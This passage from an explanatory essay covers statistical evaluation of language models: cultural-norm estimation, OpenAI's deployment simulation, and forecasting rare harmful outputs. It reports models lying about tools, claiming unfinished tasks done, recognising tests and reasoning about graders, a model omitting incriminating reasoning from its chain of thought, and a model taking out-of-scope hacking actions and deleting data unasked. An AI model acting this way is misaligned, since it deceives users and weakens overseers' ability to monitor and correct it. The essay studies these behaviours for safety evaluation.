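The norms study covered only the United States. Three of its researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), later tested whether models can estimate how norms differ between countries, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations) from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario, five times each.

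For each scenario, they compared the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies with that of the real averages. They also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the real averages, which measures whether the model put the societies in roughly the right order. The table gives the means over all the scenarios.

| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation with the real averages across societies |
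|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

These two faults compound each other. In a scenario where the spread and correlation match GPT-5's averages, if one society rates the behaviour one point higher than another, the model's estimates would on average differ in the right direction by only about 0.13 points (0.49 × 0.27). Survey noise explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues estimate that the spread is 47% to 54% of the real spread and the correlations are 0.26 to 0.40.

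The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's mean correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. Asking the models in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in English or Arabic.

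The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. This probably isn't why the models did badly, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students and comparing its answers with students' ratings raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

A model can estimate one country's norms well and still have little information about how countries differ. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes broad agreement across cultures, with subtler variation. A model that gave the same answers for every country would therefore look fairly accurate in most places, but it would be wrong where local norms differ from the shared pattern.

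Moral values show a similar pattern. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated the moral concerns of Western nations more accurately than those of other nations. According to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the pattern held in local languages and in a second dataset from 63 countries.

### How models lose disagreement

Differences within a country also tend to disappear. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 scenarios. Four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers then asked each model for its own rating of each scenario 500 times and treated the answers as a simulated population. This method was consistently among the worst for estimating how much people disagree.

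That makes sense, because the variation in a model's answers may be unrelated to the variation among people. If 60% of people approve of something and 40% disapprove, a model that always gives the most common answer will approve 500 times out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues think that training models to give the answers people prefer probably makes this worse, by pushing the models' answer probabilities towards 0 or 1.

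Asking a model directly for the standard deviation, or for the share of people who would choose each rating, generally worked better. Models therefore hold some information about disagreement that their ordinary answers do not reflect. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines this gap by comparing the distribution of opinion a model states for a group with the probabilities it gives to each answer when it responds as that group. The two can differ even on which answer is most common.

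Researchers have also tried to restore variety by giving models personas. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the age, sex, country, education and other details of 16,000 real survey respondents. Its answers about family life had a correlation of only 0.28 with the respondents' own. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas produce an American public that is more polarised than the real one but less varied within each party. In effect, the model replaces one average man with an average Democrat and an average Republican. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated samples matched human averages but varied too little, and models understated differences within identity groups.

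### How alike are different models?

If every model gives similar answers, switching between them will not restore variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8. Even answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

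In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers have no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

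They also repeated the original study's best-known example by asking 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river, so it is still unclear whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

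Models do differ in stable ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is, which produced 74.9 million ratings. On average, 32.1% of the variation in ratings came from judgements of particular words that the models shared, and 16.9% from stable differences in how each model judged particular words. The rest was noise or a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The stable differences accounted for 4.8% of the variation in ratings of pleasantness, but 34.0% in ratings of how masculine or feminine a word seems.

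For safety, it matters most whether models make the same mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found that they often do, with correlations between pairs of models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaging 0.49. If the errors were independent and equally large, averaging the four models would halve the typical error. With a correlation of 0.49, it reduces the error by only about a fifth, and averaging any number of such models could not reduce it by more than about 30%. Averaging cannot remove the errors that the models share, which was Bayes's objection to it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, adding more graders likewise brought the average closer to their common mistake.

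### Should a model agree with the average?

There is a reasonable case for using agreement with the average as a safety target. A developer has to decide what counts as rude or offensive, and a survey is a more legitimate basis for that decision than the developer's own taste, because it gives many people a say and lets outsiders check the result. Matching the average also makes a system more predictable, because people can guess how it will behave from what they know about their neighbours. And what counts as good manners depends partly on what most people think, so a robot that sings on a bus will annoy the passengers if nearly all of them dislike singing there.

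This legitimacy depends on whom the survey includes. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' answers were closest to the estimates they gave for the United States in three of four cases, and second closest in the fourth. A developer who tested only against American averages might never notice this. National averages have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people disagree considerably about scenarios set within one country.

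A mean can hide a minority's judgement even when the sample is good. Suppose everyone rates one behaviour 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, while two-thirds of people rate another 9 and the remaining third rate it 0. Both average 6, but an assistant that does the second will deeply offend one person in three. Developers could avoid this particular problem by also scoring models on how well they predict the share of people who find a behaviour unacceptable. Dillion and colleagues' results suggest that models could estimate such shares if asked.

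A better summary of opinion would not help where the common view is wrong. Quetelet's treatment of the average man as a moral ideal had the same weakness. The argument that common opinion helps to make a behaviour rude does not apply to cruelty or fraud, which harm their victims whatever other people think.

The tests also measure whether a model can predict a norm, not whether it follows it. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, admires the GPT-4.5 study but criticises a blog post by three of its authors for treating the two as the same. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China, where candidates for office wrote essays on Confucian ethics. The exams selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, and some of them governed badly.

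Finally, the average error is of almost no use for detecting rare harmful answers. GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 and the model rated 3.02. This 4.70-point error added less than 0.01 to the average error of 0.68. If the model had also rated fighting in church 9 when people rated it 0, its average error would have risen to about 0.70, still the lowest of the four models.

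## OpenAI's deployment simulation: measuring how often a model misbehaves

Researchers can count a model's harmful answers and report their prevalence, meaning how often a behaviour occurs in a stated body of use, instead of averaging the model's errors. Prevalence is fairly easy to measure once millions of people are using a model, but developers need the figure before release, while they can still fix the model or hold it back. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to get this figure with deployment simulation, a method the company published in June 2026.

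### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Another model grades each reply against written descriptions of known misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
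5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone has exchanged ten messages with the old model about a household budget and then asks it to check a total. The new model receives the whole exchange but writes only the next reply, so the simulation cannot show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had answered from the start. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

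The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. For GPT-5.4, the 20 observed rates add up to about 1.4% of replies, counting a reply twice if it had two faults.

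The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The table below gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
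|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it has not finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

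### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. Anyone who knows that invented facts are common and extremist propaganda is rare will get one. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the observed rates. GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with the same observed rates, so using them as the forecasts would have done almost as well.

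Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one, a developer might expect more of that misbehaviour in use. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the scores could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7.

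For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, little better than a coin toss. A wrong prediction about a small change usually does little harm. But developers don't know before a release which changes will be large, so they cannot simply apply the 92% figure to the next forecast.

The results did not support the researchers' main hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming every rate stays the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. An earlier version of the analysis had given p = 0.20, partly because someone had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting this error made the assumption of no change look better.

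The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, where little had changed and an assumption of no change was hard to beat. The overall score also depended heavily on a few categories. The simulation did much worse than the old rate on invented facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

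Because of this failure, OpenAI should not treat the simulation as generally better than last month's rates. But relying on last month's rates means always predicting no change. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase that the simulation forecast almost exactly.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The arithmetic may well be correct, but a user who thinks the model looked something up may trust the answer more than they should. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before the model's release. They regard this as limited evidence that the audit works, because it is only one example and the behaviour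 was relatively common.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the inputs were then the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any remaining difference had to come from the environment. The whole error is the product of two ratios:

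forecast / observed = (forecast / replay of its own conversations) × (replay of its own conversations / observed).

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures the effect of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they didn't generate the replies with the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much it helps.

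Replaying conversations is harder when the model is working as an agent, because it may edit files, run programs or send messages. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

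### Misbehaviour rates and crime rates

Some rates in the table are as steady as Quetelet's yearly crime counts. GPT-5.2 concealed uncertainty in 244.0 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 246.8, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. As with crime, the steady rate comes from many separate events, and we can learn little from it about any one of them.

But French law and society changed slowly, while a developer can retrain a model within months or change its standing instructions for every user overnight, so a steady rate is a weaker reason to expect the same rate next time. The effect of a change is easier to measure, though, because a developer can give two versions of a model the same conversations and compare the replies. Quetelet had to wait for the next year's accounts to see whether a reform had worked, and by then other things had changed too.

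Quetelet's figures were useful only if recorded crimes were a nearly fixed share of all crimes, and OpenAI's figures have the same problem if its graders catch a different share of dishonesty in each model. The graders detect dishonesty by relying on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If a new model writes down less of what it is doing, its recorded rate can fall even though it is dishonest just as often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A lower recorded rate of dishonesty in such a model would be hard to interpret.

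Quetelet's court records covered serious crime throughout France, whereas Williams and colleagues had to leave out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. Their ChatGPT sample excluded:

- business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies build products on the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- OpenAI's own employees
- temporary chats and conversations with attached files
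- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models

The forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, and a business that builds an automated service on the API may use a model in ways that ordinary ChatGPT users don't. A sample like this would also have missed the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in 2026, because they happened during evaluations and internal use.

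The traffic that remains also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The typical category's rate varied more from week to week within a single release than between releases, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from several months, but they suggest replaying the most recent ones instead.

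### When models recognise a test

A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation avoids the problem by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. They also had a monitor check GPT-5.2's chain of thought for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

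| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developers) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 1.46% |

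The first column measures only whether the model can recognise a test when asked. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs, such as the format of an exam question. Recognising the mathematics exam seems harmless, since the model rarely reasoned about its graders while taking it. The high rates of metagaming in the tests for scheming and cheating are more worrying, because a model that reasons about who is watching may act differently when it concludes that nobody is.

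Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of samples of Astra's reasoning referred to being tested, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

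Simulated deployment reduces this problem but does not always remove it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that Astra wrote down is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though a model might recognise a test without writing it down.

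### The case against relying on hard prompts alone

A search for failures cannot by itself show how often a model fails in normal use, as with the imaginary pharmacy's chatbot. OpenAI warns in the Astra document that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent those in average traffic.

A model that does better on hard prompts often does not do better in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate of such failures fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet it helped with such crime in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. A developer who tested only on hard prompts would have wrongly concluded that failures involving violent crime were becoming more common and that those involving non-violent crime had stopped.

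A collection of old failures may also contain nothing that would provoke a new kind. Nobody had written a test for calculator hacking before it appeared, but ordinary requests provoked it. Replaying more conversations takes computing power, whereas writing a new test takes time and some idea of what to look for.

Another advantage of forecasting real use is that what happens after the release can show the forecast was wrong. This isn't possible with a score on hard prompts, because it doesn't predict what customers will see. When the published forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking turned out to be wrong, OpenAI had to explain the error and find a fault in its software.

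Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the results correctly showed which of two models would misbehave less. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims, but not for replacing the private data.

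Hard prompts are still necessary. People who want to misuse a model choose their words deliberately, and once they find a request that works, they can repeat and share it. A sample of past use also contains few examples of rare but dangerous situations.

In one example from the Astra document, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same on real systems.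 But the result matters however rare such actions are in ordinary coding work, because one successful attack could affect everyone who uses the software.

OpenAI accepts this, calling its method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing and other work on rare, severe risks.

### What a sample of 700,000 can miss

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 0.003% in ChatGPT, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. To set this threshold, they assumed that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any above the threshold, which left a 0.5% chance for each kind.

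The threshold is then the rate at which a behaviour has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the sample. That rate is 0.00286%, or 2.86 per 100,000, which gives an expected 20 cases.

United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If each message gets one reply, a behaviour at the threshold would occur about 71,500 times a day (2.5 billion × 0.0000286). The prediction does not cover new behaviours rarer than that. A behaviour just below the threshold would almost certainly still appear at least ten times in the sample, but one at half the threshold, occurring about 36,000 times a day, would have only about a 54% chance of doing so.

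| Rate | Expected cases in 700,000 replies | Chance of at least ten cases | Cases a day in 2.5 billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.86 in 100,000 (the threshold) | 20 | 99.5% | 71,500 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 12,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | Almost zero | 250 |

The middle row is the limit OpenAI gives for its experiments. It does not expect the simulation to measure rarer behaviours at all. The daily figures are illustrative, because the 2.5 billion messages include many that went to other models or that the sample would have excluded. The total has probably grown since then, as OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its products had more than a billion weekly users, compared with about 700 million for ChatGPT a year earlier.

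The seriousness of 36,000 cases a day would depend on the type of misbehaviour. The harm is small and fairly easy to correct if the model pretends to have searched the web for a sum, but even the 250 cases in the last row would be far too many if it gave dangerous advice to people in a crisis.

Doubling the sample would only halve the threshold. OpenAI would have to replay 200 million conversations to expect 20 cases of a 1-in-10-million failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance, which is one of several methods for estimating rarer events. This may not work if a new model has a capability its predecessor lacked, because the old conversations may contain no requests that would prompt the model to use it.

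## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

OpenAI's deployment simulation cannot measure a behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 replies, because the sample contains too few cases. Testers can try to estimate rarer failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each input, then extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares two ways to extrapolate. One fits a normal curve to all the measurements, much as Galton did with mental ability, and the other uses only the ten measurements closest to failure.

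### The ten highest scores

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so it may refuse a request one time and give a harmful answer to the same request the next. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a model shows a given behaviour in one sampled answer to a particular input. Testing a request once reveals much less than knowing p, because a request that works once in 1,000 attempts is far more dangerous than one that works once in a billion, but both will almost certainly fail on the first try.

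Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they calculated p, the probability that the tested model would reply to a request with one particular harmful sentence, from the model's token probabilities, so they didn't have to sample thousands of answers. They tried to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from a test of 100 to 1,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

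They first converted each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.9 when p is one in 1,000 and 0.4 when p is one in two. Any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the scores cannot give an impossible result.

The simpler forecast takes the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the test, assumes that the scores are normally distributed and calculates how high the highest of n scores should be. The other forecast fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

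log S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score that one request in n should exceed. Extreme value theory provides the justification. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and the tail then forms a line of this kind.

Suppose the 1-in-1,000 request has a p of 0.1% on the line, and each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the score by 0.4. The 1-in-10,000 request then has a p of about 1%, and the 1-in-100,000 request about 4.5%. A tester who had seen only refusals could forecast that, among 100,000 such requests, there would probably be one that works about once in 22 attempts.

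| | Normal curve fitted to all scores | Line through the ten highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest p | 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) | 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) |
| Share of these forecasts that were too low | 72% | 34% |
| Average error in how often p exceeds a set threshold | 3.7 orders of magnitude | 0.8 |
| Average error in the chance of at least one harmful answer | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 1.3 |

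The second row matters a great deal for safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can miss a real failure, whereas an overestimate causes a false alarm or wastes auditors' time. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line is also biased, but towards caution.

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, is still large. The line's forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. The method's average error there was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities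 were also much higher, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

### Why the middle misleads about the tail

In a test of 1,000 requests, the ten highest scores have little influence on the mean or the standard deviation. The normal fit therefore depends mostly on requests that the model almost never answers harmfully, and these are a poor guide to how it handles the few that nearly get a harmful answer. Quetelet's curve had the same weakness, since it fitted the soldiers with ordinary chests but predicted fewer than half as many of the largest chests as were measured.

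A normal curve also assumes that each tenfold step in rarity raises the extremes by less than the one before, whereas on the straight line every step adds the same amount. The 1-in-1,000 value on a normal curve is 0.76 standard deviations above the 1-in-100 value, but the next tenfold step adds 0.63 and the one after that 0.55. In the example above, a normal curve that agreed with the line at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would give the 1-in-100,000 request a p of 2.4% instead of the line's 4.5%. A normal curve fitted to the middle of the scores can be much less accurate, because it need not match the highest scores in the test.

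But ten scores are very few, and another sample of requests could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a small test may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. They assumed that the test and later requests came from the same distribution and that nobody adapted their requests to the model's replies. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test requests to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received daily in 2025 would have to cover more than six.

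### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the line to real user messages from WildChat that carried a toxicity label, with p as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast based on 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 when they checked it on 2,050 others.

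In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain how forecasts could be either too high or too low. The standard way of plotting the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. But if even higher scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast tends to be too low.

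The forecast will also be too low if the test happens to include no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of input. If 1 message in 300 is of this kind, a test of 50 messages has an 85% chance of containing none, while 5,000 later messages will almost certainly contain several. If scores on ordinary messages can't be used to predict scores on the dangerous ones, a better method of fitting the line won't help.

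Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large "deployment", and trained the model so that the forecast from the test would match the results in the deployment. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The method only works if the developer already has examples of the rare kind of input to train on. A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in thousands of longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks.

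### Sending the same request 10,000 times

Most safety tests collect one answer, or a few, to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers from each of five open models for each of 313 harmful requests. The requests contained no tricks to get around the models' safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. For comparison, the researchers collected the single answer each model gives to each request when it always picks the most likely next token.

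| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 or more samples it gave harmful answers to more. Someone who chose between the models from one answer per request could easily have picked the one with more hidden failures.

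The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the chance that any one answer is harmful. A request that drew one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a request that drew 5,000.

A judge that makes occasional mistakes could also produce high figures. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. The judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that it wrongly flagged at most about 1 answer in 50,000. If it was equally accurate on the other models' answers, its mistakes explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. It may have been less accurate on them, but such a large difference between Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B probably reflects the models themselves.

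### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, and even that is too few to measure a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from a different source that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra farmers to learn more about them, then give each farmer less weight in the national result.

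Angell and colleagues drew the answers from an altered version of each model that was more willing to give harmful ones. Let T(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and U(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) · Σ [T(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

In the simplest case, only one answer is harmful. If the original model gives it once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it half the time, each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers from the altered model, it should appear about 250 times, and 250 × 0.0002 / 500 gives the correct probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

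The real estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For each request, the average of many such estimates approaches the true probability, provided that the altered model can give every harmful answer the original can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model gives only once in a million attempts. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of these, so the estimate will be about half of what it should be, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low.

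In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce the mix of rare answers that a model really gives. They drew a billion answers from a small model, enough to include hundreds of examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. No method, including one adapted from Angell and colleagues, was both efficient and faithful to the original mix. Training on genuine examples worked best with a large compute budget, but testers must first find those examples, which takes the computation they want to avoid.

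In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They use the model's internal representations to find unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift sampling effort towards them. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

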